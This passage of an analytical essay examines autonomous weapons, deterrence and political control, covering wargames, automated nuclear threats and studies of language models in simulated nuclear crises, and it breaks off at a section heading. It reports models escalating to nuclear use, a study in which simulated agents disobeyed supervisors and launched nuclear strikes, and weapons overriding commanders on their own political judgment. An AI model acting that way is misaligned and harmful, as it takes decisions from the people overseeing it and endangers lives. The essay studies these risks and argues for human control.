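Governments can also easily claim a malfunction when an attack was deliberate. Suppose that one in five attacks of a certain kind is a real error, and that governments always report these errors as malfunctions. If they also claim a malfunction after one in ten deliberate attacks, about 71 per cent of their claims are true. If they do so after half of their deliberate attacks, only a third are true. The more readily victims forgive such claims, the more reason an aggressor has to make false ones, which makes all such claims less credible.

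A government that says an attack was unintended can make its claim more believable by doing something a deliberate attacker would not want to do. It could ground every weapon of the same type, pull its other forces back, pay compensation or hand over the logs. Grounding is probably the most convincing in a crisis, because an aggressor would be giving up its weapons just when it needed them. But A can't ground boats it can't reach. If A apologises for the frigate on Tuesday and another boat sinks a supply ship on Wednesday, B will have trouble believing the apology, even though both sinkings have the same innocent cause.

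A also has trouble explaining the sinking. It ordered the boats to spare the frigate, but B's own jamming blocked the order. A's head of government might well find it more useful to claim, falsely, that the boats malfunctioned, because the true account sounds invented and puts part of the blame on the victim.

Psychologists have begun to study how people divide blame between machines and the humans behind them, though mostly with cars, robots and software. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants tended to see the AI as the main cause. When asked why, 26 per cent referred to intent or to what someone could have foreseen, 20 per cent to the system's autonomy and 18 per cent to the fact that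 it broke a norm.

This suggests that people are willing to separate a machine's act from its user's wishes when the machine does something the user didn't ask for. That would help a government whose weapon had really malfunctioned. It would help A less, since the boats attacked exactly the kind of ship the commander had told them to attack.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Depending on the comparison, people blamed an automated driver less than a human one, blamed it more, or blamed a robot about as much as a person. None of the participants in these experiments were from a country under attack. A government that already suspects its rival will probably look for a human decision, even where ordinary people reading calmly about a stranger's software would blame the machine.

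A wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to the military case. It compares 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an American AI weapon set to fire automatically misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Because the players advised the American side, the game can show what experts would do after their own weapon killed people by mistake, but not whether Beijing would believe them.

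### Signals that cost something

Anyone can say "we are serious" or "we didn't mean it", so political scientists pay most attention to signals that are hard to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides these into two types. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out the threat. They usually tie their hands by making a public commitment, which voters or rivals at home would punish them for abandoning.

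Sinking costs and tying hands affect the leader's later choice differently. Let *w* be how much worse a war would be for the leader than backing down. If the leader sinks a cost *s*, the outcomes are −*s* − *w* for war and −*s* for backing down. Because *s* is the same in both, the leader still prefers to back down. The opponent may still learn that the leader cares about the dispute, because a leader who cared little would not have incurred *s*. If the leader instead ties their hands by creating a cost *a* for backing down, war becomes the better choice whenever *a* is greater than *w*. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

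Soldiers stationed abroad have traditionally served both purposes. Feeding and housing them is expensive, and their deaths would make it very hard for their government to do nothing. Schelling gave the example of the Western garrison in Berlin. It was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have guaranteed that the fighting did not end there.

Uncrewed weapons usually cost less to buy and run than crewed ones, and losing one kills no crew, so the owner is under less pressure to respond. For both reasons, an opponent might conclude that a state which sends only machines doesn't care very much about the dispute.

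Sending an uncrewed weapon is a weaker sign of resolve than risking a crew, but it can make a threat to keep fighting more believable. A government that would give up after losing forty sailors might fight on for months if it were losing only boats, and an opponent who hopes to wear it down should take that into account.

### What a government does after losing a machine

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested how much the presence of a crew affects the response to an aircraft being shot down. He randomly assigned 28 people with American military experience to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The scenario was the same for every team, except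 that four teams learned the aircraft was a remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator, while the other three learned it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people on board had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams proposed responses such as a diplomatic protest, a complaint at the United Nations with a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. Some of them joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. In the other games, an army colonel said that the gloves were off, and two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

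There were only seven games, but all three teams given the crewed aircraft chose a strike and the other four did not. If those three teams would have chosen a strike whatever they read, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three was 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with 158 American officers, who picked a response from a five-step scale running from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so death alone doesn't explain the difference.

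Real cases fit the pattern loosely. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says that no wider war followed the loss of the Global Hawk because it was a drone. That probably mattered, given what Trump said, but he had also promised voters to stay out of new wars in the Middle East. Deaths don't always lead to strikes either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969 and killed all 31 people on board, the United States assembled a large naval force but did not attack.

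Restraint after a loss may also encourage opponents to cause more losses. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expected little retaliation. In a talk about his later book, described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he says that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes him as saying that drones add new rungs to the escalation ladder. Leaders can then take a step more serious than a protest but less serious than killing someone.

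This evidence all concerns remotely piloted aircraft, and only part of it applies to autonomous weapons. The players cared that nobody was on board, which is also true of an autonomous aircraft, so a government would probably show restraint after losing one too. But in Lin-Greenberg's scenario Katunian forces fired the missile, so the teams could assume that Katunia was responsible. His games don't show how a government would respond if an autonomous weapon carried out the attack, particularly if it killed people. The restraint depends on what the victim has lost, so a government whose autonomous boat sinks a frigate with two hundred sailors on board should not expect any.

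This is also a problem for allies, because if Americans won't go to war over a Predator, a row of Predators is a poor substitute for the Berlin garrison. The same reaction that keeps an incident small also gives an aggressor reason to expect few consequences. South Korea has this worry in Leys's scenario of robot sentries, and the proposed remedy is automatic retaliation.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

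Automatic retaliation is an extreme way of tying one's hands. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. If two mountaineers are roped together, one can't plausibly threaten to jump, but he can walk closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull both down. The other may then give in, even though neither has decided to die. In Schelling's account, states do something similar when they raise the risk of a war that neither side would choose.

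In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out that most methods of tying hands still leave the final choice to a person, who could back down. A computer that launches by itself removes more of that choice. They tested whether this makes a nuclear threat more credible, and a journal published the study in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

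In the experiment, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin only warns NATO vaguely against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In another, he threatens to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. Some participants read that Putin would give the order himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the NATO attack. The table shows what automation added to the effect of the explicit threat.

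| Participants | Did they think nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Were they less willing to cross it? | Did they fear an accidental launch more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

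The first group had read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for the other two groups because a real system might well include an override.

The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, yet automation made them less willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst case. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse for backing down.

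Accidents complicate the logic more than the steering wheel metaphor suggests. Schelling stressed that the threat "cross this line and I will shoot" works only if the other side also believes "stay behind it and I won't". The target's reason to comply is the difference between the risk of crossing and the risk of staying put. In the first study, automation raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by about 12 points, but it raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch without any crossing by about 13. On these numbers the difference did not grow, so a coolly calculating target would have had no more reason to obey the automated threat than the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still push people to give way. That may be true if giving way would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

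Participants in the experiments were also told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was on. Real governments would struggle to get such confirmation. In the game of chicken, the other driver sees the steering wheel fly out of the window. Software is invisible, so a government that claims to have removed its own control could have kept a hidden override. It would have good reason to keep one. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) introduces a book arguing that states generally avoid tying their hands so as not to end up in wars they don't want.

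The one well-known real system is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, so people still made the last decision. Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone. Its likelier purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to a warning.

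The case for automatic commitment is weaker still for conventional weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether their findings apply outside nuclear war. Nuclear brinkmanship relies on a disaster so large that even a small risk of it frightens everyone. A few autonomous boats can threaten only a few ships, so an opponent might accept that risk or send an old freighter first to see what the boats do.

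### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, examined several of these questions in one wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports the findings. Yuna Wong, its lead author, outlined the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

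In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that the humans didn't expect and couldn't manage. The fighting went on until people died, though the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Wong said of the deaths that "it was a different game after that". This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding about crews and suggests that a phase in which only machines are lost may not last.

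The players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, much as a government might raise the alert level of its bombers. The settings are harder to verify, because an opponent can photograph bombers on a runway, while the owner of a software setting can lie about it or reverse it in a second. A setting also takes effect whether or not anyone notices it, so a player who raised the autonomy to look determined also gave up some control over what happened next.

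RAND reports that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but also that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both can be true if allies and opponents judge a commitment by more than equipment, such as treaties, bases and what leaders say. The findings make Leys's Korean scenario seem less certain.

RAND's single game is weak evidence for any of this. Lin-Greenberg could compare results because he ran the same scenario with and without a crew. RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems, and its players might have escalated anyway. The game's designers also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, so if they expect machines to overreact, they will write that into the game. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

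RAND's researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They list this among the implications for deterrence, apart from the insights they drew from the game, so it is best treated as informed judgment. There is good reason to think they are right, because threats tend to involve things that sensors are built to detect, such as a radar locking on or a missile leaving its launcher, while a government that wants to calm a crisis often does so by holding back. During the Vietnam War, Johnson stopped bombing the North several times to show that he was willing to talk, and officials in Hanoi had to decide whether each pause was an offer, a trick or the result of bad weather. A weapon built to look for targets would detect only that there were none.

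## Could an AI system judge political reasons for itself?

An engineer might try to solve these problems by building a weapon that can work out what its government wants. Suppose each of A's boats off the island had carried a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions about most of the subjects it covers, including blockades and secret diplomacy. The frigate approaches slowly and alone, with its guns turned away. The model outputs that this looks more like an arranged visit than an attempt to run the blockade, and the boat holds its fire.

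For this to work, the model has to judge political situations correctly most of the time. It also has to have the relevant facts, some of which only two heads of government know. And A has to be willing to let a boat act on the model's conclusion when that conclusion conflicts with the boat's orders. A model could judge politics very well without having been told about the deal, and even if it had been told, it might still have no right to decide what to do about it.

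### The old British definition

For some years the British government called a machine "autonomous" only if it could do roughly this. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the government's 2017 doctrine, which defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A's original boats did not meet that definition, because nothing in them represented the purpose of the line across the approaches.

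The definition no longer applies. The UK Ministry of Defence has withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* and replaced it with *UK Air Power*. Lundgren and Wood say the definition in the 2022 edition of *UK Air Power* is less strict, though still narrower than the usual American one. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, welcomed a government policy paper that dropped the old wording. The paper instead calls it unacceptable for a system to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

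Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a House of Lords committee that perhaps no machine could meet the old definition, and that it differed from those of many other states. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain set the bar high on purpose, so that it could say it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The critics were right that a weapon can do great political damage without understanding anything. But A's boats lacked the very ability that the old definition described, and that ability seems less far-fetched now that ordinary software can write a competent page about a government's intentions.

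### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The most detailed test so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

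On each turn a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, declared what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also built in accidents, so that any move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was accidental.

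Some of the models' reasoning was good. One scenario included a warning that intelligence had credible evidence of an imminent nuclear attack by the other side, and apparently both players received it. Claude, playing against Gemini, wrote on the fourth turn that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. It correctly applied the idea of the security dilemma even though the briefing pointed to a real attack. But in another game, Claude described the spiral it was in just as accurately and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure works.

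The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in its 14 games (counting both sides when it played itself).

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Threats rarely made the other side back down. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time.

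Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to send its forces back to where they had started, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices. When the models de-escalated, they used less force but conceded nothing. This is worrying for the frigate, because B's leader asked for a small concession.

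The models also misread restraint. Near the end of a 12-turn standoff that Claude was close to winning, GPT-5.2 failed to follow up a nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" and expected a demonstration explosion at worst. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of its games when there was one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. If the deadline effect is real, an expiry time, which is one of the simplest political limits a government can set on a weapon, could itself lead the system to escalate.

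### How much of this came from the game?

The game's scoring probably explains much of the models' reluctance to concede. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore always gained less territory than standing still. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see which side was losing territory. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

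The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one, appearing weak would set off a cascade of defections among allies. In the scenario about an imminent attack, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A human player who offered a ceasefire after reading this would be ignoring the briefing. But the prompts did not fully determine how the models played, because GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario against itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

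In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar crisis with AI players who set their own goals and could write any move they liked. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson also told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered.

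If objectives do drive escalation, this is a problem for anyone who wants to put such a model in a weapon. A diplomat can go into a crisis without a fixed aim, but a commander always releases a weapon to achieve something, so the model would always have an objective.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on scenarios without having them play a game. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. Escalation is the subject of 76, and there are 25 each on arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and deciding whether to build a bomb. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and, in some versions, added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models answered each of the resulting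 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers, which the benchmark does not score or compare with a correct answer.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up under 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

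The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A weapon's designers could turn that down, which would make the answers more consistent but no more likely to be right.

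The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. That may not be a fault, since the countries' nuclear policies differ. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

In the same check, the models could answer "none of the above." On arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions. A fixed list of options can therefore hide the bargaining that makes up most of politics, and Payne's players also chose from a fixed list.

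### Do the models track political reasons?

Changing one detail at a time showed what A's boats tracked. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a similar method on language models. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against a country that could not retaliate. Launching always won the game. Touchent varied how badly the country needed to launch and the prompt's language (English or Japanese), with 30 runs of each version. The table gives the share of runs in which four of the nine models launched.

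| Model | Losing, English | Level, English | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Three of these models launched less often when there was less reason to, as tracking requires, while GPT-5.2 launched regardless. But switching to Japanese also changed the results for Sonnet and Gemini, and the language of a prompt is not a political reason. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. The added restraint is welcome, but it came from something irrelevant to the decision, like the snow in the wolf photographs, and another irrelevant change might make the model less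 restrained.

GPT-5.2 appears in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's study, used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's, and recommended using them in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The studies addressed different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who had read only one would be badly wrong about the model's behaviour in the others, and a crisis at sea would differ from all three.

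*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five language models ran rival countries in a simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. Changes to the scenario affected the models strongly, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

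In all these studies, language models play leaders or their advisers. None of them tests weapon software, which has to work from radar returns rather than a clear written summary of a crisis. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players, so their results are not evidence that people would do better. None of the studies includes the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which may well be better at this. The nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao doubts that models lack only fear. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes him as saying that they "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". For a weapon, however, what matters is whether its behaviour changes with the stakes, and Touchent's results suggest that this varies a great deal between models.

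### Facts that only the cabinet has

A future model might pass every such test and still need a lucky guess to save the frigate, because the deal existed only in a private conversation between two leaders.

A's government could in principle load its secrets onto the boats, but B might capture one. A cabinet that hesitates to tell a few hundred of its own officers what it would concede is very unlikely to store that information on an uncrewed vessel in enemy waters.

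Often a weapon cannot be given the leader's decision, because the leader has not made up her mind. When a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy had an agreed policy of striking back but did not follow it. An adviser who knew him well might have predicted this that Saturday morning. A weapon that acted on such a prediction, even a correct one, would have taken the decision away from Kennedy, who might have wanted to hear from Khrushchev before deciding.

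Leaders are also vague on purpose. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, so that China has to fear that it would and Taiwan can't count on it. An autonomous weapon that encounters a Chinese ship near Taiwan has to do something definite. China could then provoke a few of these weapons and infer from their responses whether the United States would fight.

Opponents can also fake the signs of restraint that a clever weapon looks for. Suppose that one in ten of B's warships approaching the line has permission, that 80 per cent of those come slowly with their guns turned away, and that only 5 per cent of real blockade runners do. A ship that behaves this way then has permission with a probability of

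(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Once B notices that A's boats spare such ships, it will tell its blockade runners to behave the same way. If 60 per cent of them do, the probability falls to about 13 per cent. The model could detect this behaviour as well as before, but the behaviour would now be nearly worthless as evidence. Human captains face the same tricks, but B could capture a boat and run its model through ten thousand trial approaches to find out what it lets past, which B can't do with a captain.

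Political judgement would help more where the missing facts are public or already available on board. When A's boats sank eight ships one by one, a model could have compared that number with the size of B's fleet, which is in any naval handbook, and warned how B would see the losses. It could also have taken into account some things the orders left out, such as the fact that governments rarely want their forces to sink a ship that is turning back.

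### What Petrov knew

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

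Petrov gave several reasons afterwards. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, because a first strike only makes sense if it destroys most of what the other side could fire back. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though it could not have seen them until some minutes later. He also said he had never been sure, and put the chances that the attack was real at about fifty-fifty.

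Petrov's computers had none of the knowledge behind the first reason. A modern language model would have it, since books on nuclear strategy cover it at length. His distrust of the system would be harder to reproduce. Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the system and its instructions and took only occasional shifts, so he knew how hastily it had gone into service. Colleagues tell each other such things, but manuals seldom include them. A model in his place would need that kind of information about its own sensors, and would have to discount their readings accordingly, as Claude discounted its briefing in one of Payne's games.

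This case is easy to overstate. Petrov's argument about five missiles was reasonable but not conclusive, because Soviet leaders in 1983 did fear a small, sudden strike on their command posts. If he had been wrong, people would now cite his case as a reason for officers to trust their instruments. He also did not control any missiles, and his superiors had other sources of warning and might have waited whatever he said.

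It also matters that he disobeyed nobody and launched nothing. His job was to assess the warning, and he passed his assessment up to people who could decide how to respond.

### Refusing, asking and acting alone

A weapon that overrides its commander based on its own reading of the politics is no longer under human control, even if it is trying to serve the government. The car in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example also overrode its driver when it stopped at the accident, but it was applying a law that legislators had written. The boat would be acting on its own guess at what the head of government would say. If it guessed wrong, it would act against both the commander's reasons and hers.

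Armed forces do not give their officers this freedom either. A soldier must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful, but an officer who thinks a lawful order is politically unwise can only object, ask again or resign. President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 after the general publicly challenged his policy of keeping the Korean War limited. MacArthur was sure that he understood what American interests required. (Whether a government's aims deserve this loyalty is a separate matter.)

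Some evidence suggests that models would act on their own judgment without permission. Fujimoto and Benz report a 2025 study of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues, in which simulated agents disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The study found that better reasoning did not reduce this risk.

The danger depends heavily on what the weapon does when its political assessment casts doubt on its orders. The worst case is a weapon that acts without orders, which might attack a port because it calculates that this would make B negotiate sooner. Even a peaceful act could do harm. If a boat radioed the frigate that the frigate was free to pass, B would reasonably take this as A's promise, and A's head of government would have to either honour a promise she had not made or break it.

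Asking for confirmation is much safer, and it is closest to what Petrov did. The weapon reports that something looks odd, and a person with authority, who may also know about the deal, decides. Asking would not have saved the frigate by itself, because B was jamming the link, and a boat that gets no answer still has to fire or wait. The next section covers the rules for requesting confirmation.

Refusing to fire is an intermediate case. It has a major advantage over attacking because the boat can usually still fire later. It is also compatible with human control if the government has decided in advance that a weapon may hold fire when its software identifies a political objection. Holding fire would then not be disobedience, and the software could only reduce the force the commander had authorised.

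That does not make refusal free, since a boat that wrongly spares a frigate may lose the convoy behind it. Suppose a share *h* of the attacks that the orders allow would damage the government's purpose. The software stops a share *c* of these, but it also stops a share *w* of the useful ones. If a harmful attack costs *D* and a useful one is worth *V*, the refusals do more good than harm when

*hcD* > (1 − *h*)*wV*.

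Suppose one attack in fifty is harmful, and the software refuses half of the harmful attacks and a tenth of the useful ones. If a harmful attack does twenty times as much harm as a useful one does good, the refusals prevent about twice as much harm as the good they give up. If it does only five times as much, the refusals do more harm than good. This favours refusal in a limited war with talks under way, and counts against it in a war for survival.

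Inconsistent answers cause a further problem when there are many weapons, because one boat that attacks is enough to sink the frigate. If four boats are within reach and each independently holds fire with a probability of 90 per cent, all four hold fire only about 66 per cent of the time. With all twelve in reach, the figure is 28 per cent. Engineers could make the boats share a single judgement, but this again needs a working link between them. They could also give every boat identical software that always returns the same answer to the same input, but then all the boats would probably make the same mistakes.

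A commander who has planned to stop every ship at the line will not like boats that sometimes let one through for reasons he can't predict. He may send more boats to make up for it, or ask for a switch that turns the software off.

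## What would let leaders stop or redirect weapons already released?

If a weapon cannot make political judgments, its government needs another way to give effect to decisions made after release. It can try to send the weapon new orders, or it can limit beforehand the harm the weapon will do if no orders get through. Armed forces have used some of these measures for decades and have only discussed others. All of them sacrifice some military value.

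### Limits that need no link

Short missions are the simplest protection against staleness. Suppose that a cabinet in a crisis reverses some important decision about force once every three days on average, at unpredictable moments. The chance that it has done so within *t* days of a weapon's release is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/3).

The risk is about 0.2 per cent for a torpedo that runs for ten minutes, 4 per cent after three hours, 28 per cent after a day, and 63 per cent after the three days that A's boats had off the island. The rate is invented, but whatever the rate, the risk for short missions grows roughly in proportion to their length.

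Shorter missions require a larger fleet. If a boat needs six hours to reach the line and six to get home, a 24-hour mission leaves it 12 hours on station, so A needs 24 boats to keep 12 in place. With 72-hour missions, it would need 15.

A narrow search area has a similar effect, because fewer unexpected things can happen in it. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor. Each shell released two small munitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at any vehicle they found. A commander who fired one at a column of tanks had therefore already made almost every important decision. The US Army used the shells in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles.

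The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition could loiter and search a much larger area. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, explained that Pentagon leaders feared unintended engagements, especially as the search area and mission length grew. They were right that those were the two dangerous settings. But armed forces want weapons that can search mainly for cases in which nobody knows where the enemy is, and a weapon confined to a small area is of no use in those cases.

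Caps on the number of attacks address aggregation, and they matter most when leaders can't see the total rising. In one of Deveraux's imagined missions, munitions circle over a supply road deep in enemy territory and attack any convoy of three or more vehicles. He notes that strikes could happen without any human knowing. A cap could stop the munitions after a set number of strikes until headquarters authorises more, but the enemy can use up the cap by sending old, empty lorries first.

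A forced pause would make weapons wait for a fixed period after an attack before they attacked again. It gives leaders time, so it is mainly a remedy for flash escalation. In the exchange over the strait, both leaders heard about the fighting after seven minutes, so with a ten-minute pause on A's side, they would have known about it before A's next attack. A's weapons could still shoot down incoming missiles during the pause, but not attack the battery that had launched them. Small drones usually can't defend themselves that way, so A might lose the whole swarm. A government might still accept that loss when the drones are cheap and carry nobody.

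### Reaching the weapon

The obvious remedy is to recall the weapon, which works well as long as the communications link does. Operators can retarget current Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight by satellite, and can call off a Switchblade, a small loitering munition, just before it hits. A's head of government needed no more advanced technology than this to save the frigate.

An enemy can fake a recall order as well as block one. In 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang with orders not to surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as a trick and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commanding officer flew in and relieved him in person. An autonomous weapon also needs proof that a recall is real. Cryptography can provide it in milliseconds, and the weapon needs to carry only a key for checking orders, which can't be used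 to forge them. Headquarters would hold the separate key for signing orders, and anyone who stole it could recall the whole force.

Jamming is harder to deal with. Both sides in Ukraine fly small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The pilot keeps full control until impact, but the cable is heavy, catches on things, and limits the drone's range, so it would be no use to twelve boats roaming the sea for three days.

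The frigate could have carried the message. Before release, A might have stored a few single-use passes on the boats, each good for one ship for one hour. A's head of government could then have read one out to B's leader over their private channel, and the frigate could have sent it to the boats by signal lamp. A's planners would have needed to foresee only that the cabinet might want to make a concession, not which one. B could have hidden supplies on board, but one frigate can't carry enough to feed a garrison for long. This is only a sketch, and a real version would need a lot of testing against forgery.

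### Asking first

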